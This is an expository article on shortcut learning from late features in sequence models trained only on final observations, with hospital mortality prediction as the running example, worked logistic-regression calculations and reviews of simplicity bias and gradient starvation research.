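# Shortcut learning from late features in sequence models trained only on final observations

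## Predicting from a sequence that is still growing

Shortcut learning from late features can affect any model that must predict an outcome while data are still coming in. Developers train such a model on past cases with known outcomes, and often use each case only once, as it stood when its record closed. If some input reveals the outcome only near the end of a record, the model can come to depend on that input. It then predicts well on complete records but badly at all earlier points, the only ones at which a prediction could still change anything.

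In *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*, Chen (2024) states the problem as a thought experiment. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event, such as death, to happen. Chen's examples include a customer cancelling a subscription, a coma patient waking up and a convicted criminal reoffending. Most measurements of the failure come from hospitals, so the running example here is a hospital patient.

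### The task and its notation

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, imagine a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain. The cause turns out to be appendicitis. The patient goes into septic shock, then has a cardiac arrest and dies several days after arriving. Early in the stay, the record lists only the abdominal pain.

Suppose staff record sets of measurements at 0, 6, 20, 50 and 71 hours after admission, and the patient dies at hour 72. After each set, a model estimates the probability of death within the next 24 hours. Hospitals run such models either when new data arrive, such as a laboratory result, or at fixed intervals, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025).

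The whole ordered list of measurements is the sequence, and each set of measurements is one step in it. A prefix is the part of the sequence observed up to a given step. Chen writes the sequence of training patient i as

X_i = ( (U_i^(1), V_i^(1)), (U_i^(2), V_i^(2)), …, (U_i^(M_i), V_i^(M_i)) )

where M_i is the number of steps, U_i^(m) stands for the inputs recorded at step m, and V_i^(m) is the timestamp of that step. The patient with appendicitis has M_i = 5, V_i^(1) = 0 and V_i^(4) = 50. Sequences can differ in length and the gaps between steps can be uneven, as they are here. For a new patient, whose sequence has no known last step, Chen writes x, and x^(≤m) for its first m steps.

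At step m, the model estimates the probability that the event will happen within some duration t after the timestamp v^(m), given the prefix x^(≤m) and that the event has not happened yet. When any of several events could happen first, as when a coma patient may either wake or die, the model estimates one such probability for each.

The correct answer changes from step to step. Chen counts the observed time Y_i from the last timestamp in the record, so the time remaining at step m is Y_i + (V_i^(M_i) − V_i^(m)). Here Y_i is one hour. At step 2 the patient has 1 + (71 − 6) = 66 hours to live, so the correct answer to the 24-hour question is no. At step 4 the patient has 1 + (71 − 50) = 22 hours, so the correct answer is yes.

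Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021), in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, supply the vocabulary for the timing. The prediction time is the moment at which the model makes its prediction. The observation window is the period before it from which the inputs come, and the prediction window is the period after it in which an event counts as a hit. For a prediction at hour 50, then, the observation window could run from hour 0 to hour 50, and the prediction window runs from hour 50 to hour 74. Lead time is the time between a prediction and the event it predicts, in this case 22 hours. (Lauritsen and colleagues attach the term to something else, a delay that developers insert between the prediction time and the start of the prediction window.)

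Some records end before the event, which statisticians call censoring. If the patient had moved to another hospital at hour 71, alive, the first hospital's records would not show what happened next. Chen warns against discarding censored cases, since the people in them may have characteristics that make the event less likely. A censored record can still provide some answers. In this example, the patient was alive at hour 44, so the correct 24-hour answer at hour 20 is no. The answer at hour 50 is unknown because its window closes at hour 74, after the record ends.

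Researchers most often evaluate a model by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every pair correctly gives 1. For a growing sequence, the AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing which prefixes the model scored. Researchers can score every test patient once, from the last step, or score everyone on the first hour of data, then on the first two hours, and so on. Chen notes that this practice is not standardised.

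### Chen's magical feature

Chen describes a hypothetical case in which the last step of every training sequence contains a "magical feature" that predicts with certainty which event will happen within the next hour. The feature is missing or useless at all earlier steps. The developers train the model only on complete sequences, a practice that can be called final-only training.

In the running case, a field that had been blank for four steps would fill in at hour 71 and announce a death within the hour. Training consists of adjusting the model until its outputs match the known outcomes, and this one field is enough for a perfect match. Nothing in the training data then obliges the model to learn what a rising pulse or a falling blood pressure means. (That neural networks tend to settle on the easy input even when harder ones would also help is a separate matter, with its own theory.)

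When the hospital uses the model at hour 6, the field is blank, and the model was never trained on an example with a blank field. Its output may therefore carry no information about the patient. At hour 71 the output is correct, with a lead time of one hour. The model would have an AUROC of 1 on complete records, but its AUROC on the first six hours could be near 0.5.

Chen writes that the model "could" learn to rely only on the feature, in an extreme case built to show a mechanism. Chen attributes the problem to sampling bias in the training data, and says it would go away if the length of each training sequence were random and independent of the inputs, the event and the censoring. Hospital records fall far short of this condition. They end because the patient has died or has recovered enough to go home, so the last step of a record is an unusual moment in the patient's stay.

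Final-only training is also a realistic assumption. Chen's worked example of a model for growing sequences is Dynamic-DeepHit, a neural network that Lee and colleagues published in 2019. As Chen presents it, the part of the training objective that fits observed event times uses only the prediction from the final step of each sequence. Chen recommends training on every prefix as well.

### Leakage, late features and shortcuts

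Many real records contain inputs that come close to a magical feature, though none has a true one. The literature tends to call all of these inputs leakage, but they differ in a way that affects what developers should do about them.

Leakage in the strict sense means that the training or test inputs contain information that will not be available at prediction time. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) gives the classic, somewhat wider definition: information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". Diagnostic billing codes are a clear example of strict leakage when predictions are made during a hospital stay, because hospitals finalise the codes only after discharge. Ramadan and colleagues trained three kinds of model on these codes alone to predict in-hospital death, using 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. The AUROCs ranged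 from 0.971 to 0.976, higher than those of published models that had access to the rest of the record. The codes with the most weight included cardiac arrest, brain death and an encounter for palliative care.

The same authors reviewed 92 published models that predicted an outcome within a single admission and found that 37 of them used that admission's codes, even though the database's documentation warns against it. Other cases are harder to spot. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes an audit of the model's previous version, which was meant to predict death from the first 48 hours. The audit found that its inputs included the total length of the intensive-care stay, which isn't known before discharge. The authors removed that input and replaced all their earlier results.

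A late feature is different because it is legitimate when it appears. Suppose that at hour 70 a doctor notes that the family has agreed to comfort care. A model can properly use that note at hour 71, but the note did not exist at hour 6. *From Sentiment to Signal*, an article on the use of clinical notes in critical care, describes such language as the consequence of a decision already taken, and concludes that a model that detects it "has learned nothing modifiable". Albu and colleagues give the example of a mortality prediction made as staff disconnect the ventilator after the family has decided to withdraw care, when the model is detecting an outcome the staff already know.

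A shortcut is a property of the trained model, whereas leakage and late features are properties of the data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. "Predict death if the notes mention comfort care, otherwise predict survival" is such a rule, as is the equivalent rule based on the billing code for brain death. The presence of a late feature in the records does not prove that a model has learned a shortcut. A model could use the comfort-care note at hour 71 and still predict well from pulse and blood pressure at hour 6. Finding out whether it does requires testing it on prefixes, not just inspecting its list of inputs.

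The literature uses the term "leakage" more loosely than this. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, define it as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or pre-processed the data. Chen's magical feature is leakage under that definition, because the spurious relationship comes from sampling only final steps. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, also count fever and a fast heart rate as leakage when they date from a period in which sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was already obvious to clinicians but had not been formally labelled.

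The strict sense is still more useful because the remedies differ. Developers can delete a billing code without losing anything the model could have used in deployment, but deleting the comfort-care note removes information that would be available at hour 71.

### Why late features pass the usual checks

Developers checking for leakage usually look for columns the model should not use. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) lists the common precautions in models that predict when a patient will go home: filtering by timestamp, leaving out discharge summaries and deleting explicit discharge terms. These precautions follow the principle that *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) calls the "no time machine rule".

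In a final-only training set, the prediction time for the patient with appendicitis is hour 71. The comfort-care note dates from hour 70, so the rule allows it. On the ward at hour 6, the note does not exist and its field is empty, which the rule also allows. The check therefore misses the problem, which is that all prediction times in training lie at the end of a record, while most of those on the ward do not. Inspecting columns one at a time cannot reveal this difference.

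Deleting suspicious terms does not help much, because the hint is seldom in only one place. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing* points out that planning for discharge shows up in ordinary progress notes well before the formal discharge. Sometimes the hint is not in any clinical column. Lasko and colleagues describe a common way of building a training set in which records of patients with the event run from admission to the event, while records of patients without it cover the whole stay. The time since admission then reveals part of the answer, as do events typical of the days before discharge, such as weaning from a ventilator.

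In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) describe how clinicians' own actions can become a shortcut for a model. If a doctor suspects that a patient is getting worse and orders a test, the order may already be in the record when the model runs. The model can use the order without drawing on future information, but good performance with it is no evidence of good performance before anyone was suspicious. They cite an early sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of hospital record software, which had an AUROC of 0.62 over all predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When predictions made after the first sign of treatment planning were excluded, the AUROC was 0.47, no better than chance.

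Cutting the data in this way also changes which patients and moments remain in the test, a problem Yang and colleagues warn of in such comparisons, so that gap does not measure how much of the model's performance came from clinicians' suspicions. Not every model shows such a gap. The AUROC of an updated version of the Epic model fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 under a similar restriction, which ended the evaluation at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture if that came before the sepsis criteria were met.

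It seems right to me that a model predicting at hour 71 should use whatever the record contains, including the scan order and the note, since both are known by then. Lasko and colleagues observe that a radiologist also wants to know who ordered the scan and why, and they see no reason to deny a model the same help. This argument doesn't apply at hour 6, when neither the order nor the note exists and the model has only the pulse, the blood pressure and an unexplained pain as inputs.

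## What final-only training does to the learning problem

Training adjusts a model to minimize its loss, the penalty for wrong predictions averaged over a set of examples. In final-only training, this set differs from the set of examples the model is used on.

### Two averages

Write Z_i^(m) for the correct answer about patient i at step m, for instance whether the patient dies within 24 hours, and ℓ for the penalty on a single prediction. With n patients and a model f, final-only training minimises

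L_final(f) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ( f(X_i^(≤M_i)), Z_i^(M_i) )

Each patient contributes one term, taken from the last step. A hospital that uses the model needs a different average to be small:

L_use(f) = Σ_m q(m) · E[ ℓ( f(x^(≤m)), z^(m) ) ]

Here q(m) is the share of the hospital's predictions made at step m, and E is the average over patients still under observation at that step. For the patient with appendicitis, L_final has one term, at hour 71, and L_use has five.

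Survival analysis normally includes only patients who are still under observation. *MultiSigBERT* (2026), a paper on cancer survival, fixes a prediction time, keeps only the patients still under observation then, and takes inputs only from a window that ends at that time.

L_use weights every prediction equally, so a patient with 50 sets of measurements has ten times the weight of a patient with five. Weighting every patient equally is also reasonable, and the two averages can differ. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*, discuss the same choice for teeth. People with few teeth left tend to have teeth in poor condition, so an average over teeth looks healthier than an average over people. The choice makes no difference when the number of observations per person is unrelated to their condition. A hospital worried about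 the number of false alarms would weight predictions equally. Both weightings include the early steps, which have no weight in L_final.

### What the training loss leaves open

L_final depends on the model only through its outputs on complete sequences. Suppose that every complete sequence has the late feature filled in, and that a model f fits these sequences well. A second model, g, could copy f whenever the feature is present and otherwise predict a 1% probability of death. Both models would have the same L_final and the same score on any held-out test set of complete records. Collecting more complete records would not distinguish them, even though their L_use can differ greatly.

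Machine-learning researchers call this situation underspecification. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a way to expose it, which is to train several models that perform alike on familiar data but behave differently on other data. The number of such models a developer can train indicates how far the data are from determining a single solution. The paper concludes that validation on familiar data is not a reliable way to choose a model for unfamiliar data.

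Mathematical guarantees about training do not solve this problem, because they cover only inputs like those in the training set. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (Kim, Lai and Zhang, 2026) proves one such guarantee for predictions from data collected at the start of observation. If censoring is independent of the event time given the inputs, minimising a suitably weighted loss recovers the true survival probabilities as the training set grows. A similar guarantee for training on complete sequences would ensure correct probabilities only for complete sequences.

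### A ten-step example

A small example shows what a model can do on inputs where training did not constrain its output. The figures come from an original calculation, not a published experiment.

Each patient's sequence has ten steps, and half of the patients have the event. A signal appears at step one and does not change afterwards. It indicates the correct outcome for 80% of patients with the event and 80% of those without it. A flag that is always right appears at step ten. The hospital wants a prediction at every step. The best possible accuracy is 80% at steps one to nine and 100% at step ten, a mean of 82%.

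The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to get the log-odds of the event (the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability):

log-odds = b + w_s × signal + w_f × flag

The signal is +1 if it points to the event and −1 if it points away from it. The model predicts an event when the log-odds are above zero. Training uses only step ten, starts with all three weights at zero and applies no penalty to large weights. It follows gradient flow, an idealised form of standard training in which the weights move continuously in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

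**Case A: the flag is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise.** The flag is also 0 at steps one to nine, so a flag that has not appeared yet looks the same as one that rules out the event. In the training set, 10% of patients have a positive signal but no event. Their input at step ten is a signal of +1 and a flag of 0, for which the model must learn to answer "no event". But every patient with a positive signal has the same input at step three, and 80% of them will have the event.

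A model that fits the whole training set therefore predicts "no event" for everyone at steps one to nine. Its accuracy at these steps is 50%, and its recall, the share of actual events that it predicts, is zero. Its mean accuracy over all ten steps is (9 × 50% + 100%)/10 = 55%. Getting the last 10% of training patients right lowers accuracy at the early steps from 80% to 50%. A neural network with the same two inputs would fail in the same way as logistic regression if it fitted the training set perfectly.

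With longer training, the predicted probability of an event at the early steps keeps falling towards zero, so the penalty for missed events grows without limit while the training loss shrinks. The AUROC at any single early step still stays at 0.80, because w_s remains positive and patients with a positive signal score slightly higher than the others. A developer who looked only at AUROC would not notice that the model never predicts an event.

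Inputs coded like this are common in medical data. *Temporal bias in case-control design* (Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, 2021) used them in a logistic regression that predicted childbirth. In that study, models trained on windows counted back from the delivery produced many false negatives.

**In case B, the flag is +1 for an event, −1 for no event, and 0 before step ten.** No training example contains a flag of 0. Many different weights fit the training data. If w_f is large enough, the training loss is close to zero whether w_s is 1.39, 0 or −1.39. But at steps one to nine, models with those three values of w_s are right 80%, 50% and 20% of the time.

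The training procedure has to choose among them. Gradient flow keeps b at zero, by symmetry, and makes w_f grow without limit. Patients whose signal is right push w_s up, and patients whose signal is wrong push it down. Each patient's push is proportional to the model's remaining error on that patient. Once w_f is large, this error is roughly e^−(w_f + w_s) for the first group and e^−(w_f − w_s) for the second. The two pushes balance when

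0.8 × e^(−w_s) = 0.2 × e^(w_s)

The flag's weight cancels, leaving e^(2w_s) = 4, so w_s = ½ ln 4 ≈ 0.69. A model trained on the signal alone would learn a weight of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, the correct log-odds for a signal that is right 80% of the time. At the early steps, the model trained with the flag therefore gives a probability of 2/3 instead of the correct 0.8, a mild form of gradient starvation.

The error does not reduce accuracy, because 2/3 and 0.8 are both above one half. It matters if the hospital acts on the probabilities. With an alarm set at 75%, a correct model would raise the alarm at step one for every patient with a positive signal, while this model would raise none before step ten.

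| Model | Accuracy, steps 1–9 | Accuracy, step 10 | Mean | Early probability of an event, positive signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-only, Case A | 50% | 100% | 55% | falls towards 0 |
| Final-only, Case B | 80% | 100% | 82% | 0.67 |
| Prefix-trained, told the step number | 80% | 100% | 82% | 0.80 |

The prefix-trained model in the last row reaches the best possible accuracy with either coding. In Case A, it needs the step number as a separate input that marks step ten. Without this input, the model cannot distinguish a flag that rules out the event from one that has not appeared yet, and its mean accuracy is 81%. Giving the step number to the final-only model would not reliably help, because the number is ten in all of its training examples.

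Case B fits a general theorem. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied logistic regression on data whose two classes can be separated perfectly. They proved that, from any starting point, the weights grow without limit and their direction approaches the maximum-margin solution, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. In Case B, that solution puts all its weight on the flag. The approach is very slow because the flag's weight grows only with the logarithm of training time. Soudry and colleagues also note that other optimisers, such as Adam, have a different bias, so the value of 0.69 is specific to gradient descent.

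A survey, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), uses this theorem to explain why trained models often do well on new data, since predictors with a large margin tend to generalise. That explanation concerns new cases drawn in the same way as the training cases, so it gives no reason to expect good predictions from a prefix.

Final-only training thus allows the failure but does not make it inevitable. The patients, the signal and the training procedure were the same in both cases, and only the code for the flag changed. *Predicting is not Understanding* warns that good performance on unfamiliar data can be an accident when more than one solution fits the training data. The 80% in Case B is an accident of this kind, so it is not evidence that the method is safe.

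### When the last step is a random step

Chen's condition, random sequence lengths that are independent of the inputs, the event and the censoring, works by bringing the training loss close to L_use. Under final-only training, the expected loss is an average over the possible lengths:

Σ_m P(M = m) · E[ ℓ( f(x^(≤m)), z^(m) ) | M = m ]

If the length is independent of everything else, the sequences that stop at step m are a representative sample of all sequences at step m. Dropping the condition "M = m" then leaves the average unchanged, and the loss becomes L_use with P(M = m) in place of q(m). Final-only training is then a form of prefix training in which each patient supplies one randomly chosen prefix.

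Both halves of the condition are necessary. In the ten-step example, the length is always ten, so it is independent of the signal, the flag and the outcome, but the failure in Case A still occurs because the length is not random.

Random lengths may still not be enough if short sequences are rare. If a lottery in the ten-step example stops 20% of 1,000 records at a random step before the tenth, Chen's condition holds exactly. With the coding of Case A, the input "positive signal, flag 0" then comes from 100 patients whose records stop early, of whom 80 will have the event and 20 will not, and from 80 patients with complete records and no event. With 80 events and 100 non-events for this input, the model still predicts "no event" at steps one to nine, and its mean accuracy is still 55%. More data would not change the proportions. The prediction changes only when more than a quarter of the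 records stop early.

Giving the model the step number solves this problem because the 80 complete records then no longer affect its estimate for the early ones. In Case B, the code itself separates the two groups, and any share of early endings eventually moves the probability back to 0.8. Chen's condition is therefore sufficient if every prediction step occurs among the training lengths, the model can tell the steps apart, and there are enough examples of each. If the model cannot tell the steps apart, the training lengths must also roughly match the prediction times.

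Having too few examples of some kinds can be a serious obstacle to learning. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) trained language models to add numbers of up to 60 digits. When they drew the numbers evenly from the whole range, about 90% had 60 digits, and the chance of drawing one with 50 digits or fewer was about one in ten billion. A model trained on these numbers had an accuracy of 100% on tests with the same mix of lengths, but 1.4% on tests in which all lengths were equally common.

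How many examples a model needs at each sequence length depends on its architecture. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) compared transformers with recurrent networks, which update a running summary at each step. The models had to add a list of integers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. In one set of experiments, they saw only the final answer during training, and the lengths were evenly spread. The transformers failed on all but the smallest problems, while the recurrent networks learned larger ones from far fewer examples. The researchers also found that what transformers learned at one length helped little or not at all at others, and that training on other lengths sometimes did harm. Adding more long sequences may therefore not make up for a shortage of short ones when training a transformer.

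There is some evidence, however, that transfer from long sequences to short ones, which final-only training requires, is easier than the reverse. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (Zavoral, Variš and Bojar, 2024) found that transformers trained on simple text-editing operations could often handle sequences shorter than those in training but had great difficulty with longer ones. In the ten-step example, the early signal looks the same at step three as at step ten, but the flag changes. The difficulty comes from that change rather than from length itself, so success at editing shorter strings is only weak evidence that a model could handle it.

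### How real sequences end

Death breaks the independence condition by definition, since a hospital takes no measurements afterwards. On a ward that measures 100 patients every morning, ten might die on the first day and the other 90 go home on the fifth, each with five sets of measurements. In a final-only training set, every one-step sequence belongs to a patient who died within 24 hours. But when the model is used on the ward, all 100 patients have a one-step sequence on the first morning, and only ten are about to die. A model that has learned to associate one step with death would give all 100 a risk near 100%, when the average risk is 10%. Sequence length alone is enough to cause this error, without any late feature.

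Discharge can cause the opposite error. If healthy patients leave after a day and the sickest stay for weeks, short training sequences come mostly from people who recovered, and the model will tend to underestimate everyone's risk on the first day.

*D‐optimal designs for multiarm trials with dropouts* sets out the usual statistical classification of dropout, where a series of measurements stops early. Dropout is completely random if its probability is constant, random if it depends only on information already observed, and informative if it depends on unobserved values. Chen's condition is close to completely random dropout. Random dropout is enough for many statistical methods. Seaman and colleagues note, for example, that a standard model of repeated measurements gives consistent estimates under random dropout, but such a model uses all of a person's measurements, not only the last.

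The second type may not be enough for final-only training. Suppose recording stops as soon as a comfort-care note appears. The decision to stop depends only on observed information, so this is random dropout in the statistical sense. But every training sequence then ends with the note, so the model never learns what to predict without it.

Even if all records were cut at a fixed hour, the number of steps would still depend on health, because patients tend to have more measurements when they are unwell (*Bias in mixed models when analysing longitudinal data subject to irregular observation*, 2024). *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects* (2026) separates this pattern into when a patient visits and whether the clinician orders a particular test. In the US research database All of Us, even patients with at least one glucose result had one at a median of only 9.1%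 of their outpatient visits. A sequence with many glucose results may therefore indicate that a doctor was concerned, whatever the results were.

Sequences outside medicine also end for reasons connected to the outcome. A coding agent, a language model that edits and runs software by itself, usually stops when it submits its solution. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on 500 programming tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. A model trained on complete runs to predict failure could use length as a shortcut, and it would then predict success at the start of every run because all runs start short.

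The shortcut would be unreliable even on complete runs. Across tasks, longer runs fail more often because hard tasks take more steps and are more likely to fail. But when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, the agents that succeeded tended to do more work, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for those that failed. A predictor that had learned "long means failure" from a mixture of tasks would therefore tend to rank agents wrongly if a software team ran several of them on one task.

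## Why neural networks favour an easy late feature

In Case B of the ten-step example, training happened to leave the early signal with a useful weight. Experiments on images and synthetic data suggest that neural networks often do worse, because training tends to make them rely on the input that is easiest to use.

### Four levels of decision rule

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A standard network with three fully connected layers easily classifies new pictures with the same layout. On pictures that break the link between shape and position, its accuracy falls to that of random guessing, because it has learned to classify by position instead of shape.

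The authors sort decision rules into four nested levels. The first contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "answer star if any pixel is white", since both shapes contain white pixels. The second contains the rules that fit the training pictures, including some that only memorise them. Rules at the third level also work on new pictures of the same kind. These include rules that use location or the number of white pixels, which differs because the moons are smaller than the stars. Only the intended rule, which uses shape, reaches the fourth level, because it still works when position and size change.

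"Predict death if the field at hour 71 announces it" is a third-level rule, since it fails only on prefixes.

In this account, the rule a network learns depends on its architecture, training data, loss and optimiser. A convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in a picture. Cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

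### Simplicity bias

"Easy" needs a definition that doesn't depend on what the network ends up learning. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure how easy a feature is by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. One piece is enough if high values mean one class and low values the other, but the boundary needs four if the classes alternate across five bands of values.

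In one set of experiments, researchers built datasets with one simple feature and many complex five-band features, each sufficient for perfect accuracy on its own. After training, they shuffled the values of chosen features among the test examples, which breaks any link with the correct answer. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature, but did not change when they shuffled all the complex features at once. The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. When the researchers removed the simple feature before training, networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so a lack of capacity does not explain why networks ignored them when the simple feature was present.

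They also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer. The data had d inputs, of which one was a simple feature, one was a three-band feature and the rest were noise. After a small number of training steps, and with logarithmic factors left out, the weights satisfy

|w_simple| / |w_three-band| ≳ √d

The weights on the three-band feature barely move from their random starting values.

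A late feature can have this effect even if it is imperfect. In another experiment, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features could give 100%. Fully connected networks still relied on the simple one alone and scored about 95% on test data. A search over learning rates and other training settings did not change this.

Later work has qualified the claim that networks completely ignore complex features. Shah and colleagues had also joined pictures of the digits 0 and 1 to pictures of cars and trucks, so that either half was enough to identify the class. The outputs of four well-known image networks depended only on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicles. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examined the highest-ranked components of networks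 trained on this task and found that they generally do respond to the vehicles. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) offers a possible explanation. In the vision models it studied, earlier blocks of layers mostly encoded the misleading feature, while later blocks caused the loss of the useful one. A clinical model might therefore represent a falling blood pressure internally but ignore it in its risk estimate.

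Recent work supports the broader claim that networks learn simple patterns first. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for the study of training dynamics, reports that networks of different sizes and architectures learn differences between class averages first, then correlations, and only later more complicated statistics. It also warns that this order may come from the data, because simple patterns may just be the ones that occur most often. For sequences, *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) notes that transformers typically learn low-order interactions before higher-order ones. A field that records a patient's death involves no interaction, while a pulse that rises as blood pressure falls involves at least two inputs and several steps.

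### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes which feature wins. Gradient starvation is a proposed reason why the others do not catch up. As in the ten-step example, each patient's push on a weight in logistic regression is proportional to the model's remaining error, so the weight of input j changes in proportion to

Σ_i (y_i − p_i) · x_ij

where y_i is 1 if patient i died and 0 otherwise, p_i is the predicted probability of death, and x_ij is the value of the input. At the start of training, p_i is 0.5, and a patient who died contributes half of x_ij. Once the late field has raised p_i to 0.99, the same patient contributes a hundredth of x_ij, which is 50 times less. The reduction applies to the weight on the pulse as well, even though the pulse did nothing to improve the prediction.

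*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Write s_i for the strength of feature i in the training data, and z_j* for the network's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

Making feature i stronger makes the network respond less to feature j. The paper proves this in a simplified setting, with two coupled features of unequal strength and a network so wide that its output is close to a linear function of its weights. The proof concerns the solution that training reaches. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), which finds a similar preference in image networks, points out that the original paper did not explicitly show gradients shrinking during training.

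Their best-known experiment uses coloured digits. The network has to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so reading the shapes perfectly gives 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label in 80% to 90% of training pictures but only 10% of test pictures. A network with standard training scored 23.7% on the test, while one trained on greyscale versions scored 73.0%. The shapes were therefore learnable, but the network trained with colour made little use of them. Colour was also the better predictor during training, so the result could reflect either starvation or a sensible preference for the more informative input.

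The paper also discusses a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. According to the paper, learning what the arrows mean does no harm in itself, but a network can fit the whole book by following them, so training no longer pushes it to learn chess. The same is true of the comfort-care note at hour 71.

But a shortcut can also help a model learn the intended rule. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to decide whether the sum of five integers was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number, or in another version the first, was odd or even. When the shortcut was right in 90% of training examples, 77% of runs with a two-layer, two-head model reached perfect accuracy on a test in which the shortcut was always wrong. No run did so when the shortcut was right half the time and therefore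 carried no information. At 90%, one-layer models succeeded in at most 7% of runs.

The proposed explanation begins with starvation, in which the examples that fit the shortcut produce almost no gradient once a model has learned it. The exceptions then dominate training, and a model with enough capacity can switch to the true rule. In the largest-number version with a 90% shortcut, the exceptions produced roughly 9 to 17 times as much gradient as the other examples. The evidence for this explanation is correlational. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 15 of the 21 runs that had escaped the shortcut later fell back to near-shortcut performance.

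The 10% of exceptions is the important condition for late features. Chen's magical feature has no exceptions, so no example in a final-only training set would train the model to rely on it less. An ordinary comfort-care note has a few, such as patients who recover after the family has agreed to comfort care. It is unknown whether these are enough to make a clinical model learn from earlier measurements.

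### Predictive and available features

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. The coloured digits combine these two properties. They varied availability by increasing a feature's scale and by hiding it behind layers of nonlinear transformation.

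To measure excessive reliance, they compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data:

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

Reliance on the shortcut feature here means how closely a model's decisions follow it, minus how closely they follow the other feature. When the two features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it, but a single hidden layer with a standard nonlinear activation was enough to produce it.

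Their theory for a wide two-layer ReLU network predicts that the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's availability and μ is the distance of its class averages from zero, which increases with predictivity. On their scale, a feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. Taken literally, the formula implies that the network becomes more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature is about 1.24 times as available. The derivation relies on several approximations, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the exact figure.

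The same pattern appeared in photographs. The researchers trained an image network to classify birds whose appearance indicated the correct class 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy fell sharply on test pictures where bird and background disagreed, far more than an optimal classifier's would have. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on those pictures.

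In a hospital record, the comfort-care note is highly available if it is a single field that is filled or empty. Deterioration is less available, because the model has to combine pulse, blood pressure and time across several steps to detect it. This comparison is an inference, since none of these experiments measured availability in medical records.

The magical feature is perfectly predictive on complete records, so the optimal classifier for those records relies on it entirely. A network that does the same has no shortcut bias by Hermann and colleagues' measure. Final-only training can therefore cause the failure without any bias specific to neural networks, as it did with logistic regression in Case A. The bias matters more when the late feature is imperfect, because an optimal classifier would then also give weight to the pulse and blood pressure.

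More data does not necessarily help. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. The cost of a predictor p is

cost(p) = L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that result from its imperfect predictions. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a rule based on the late field takes 100 bits to describe and a rule based on vital signs takes 1,000. If the second rule saves 0.1 bits per patient, it becomes cheaper after 9,000 patients. If the late field is already perfect on complete records, the second rule saves nothing, and no number of patients is enough.

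In tests on coloured digits, networks relied on different features depending on the amount of data, as the theory predicted. The theory also allows the opposite effect, in which a larger dataset makes it worthwhile to learn a complicated but unreliable cue that networks would ignore with less data.

### A single point in a time series

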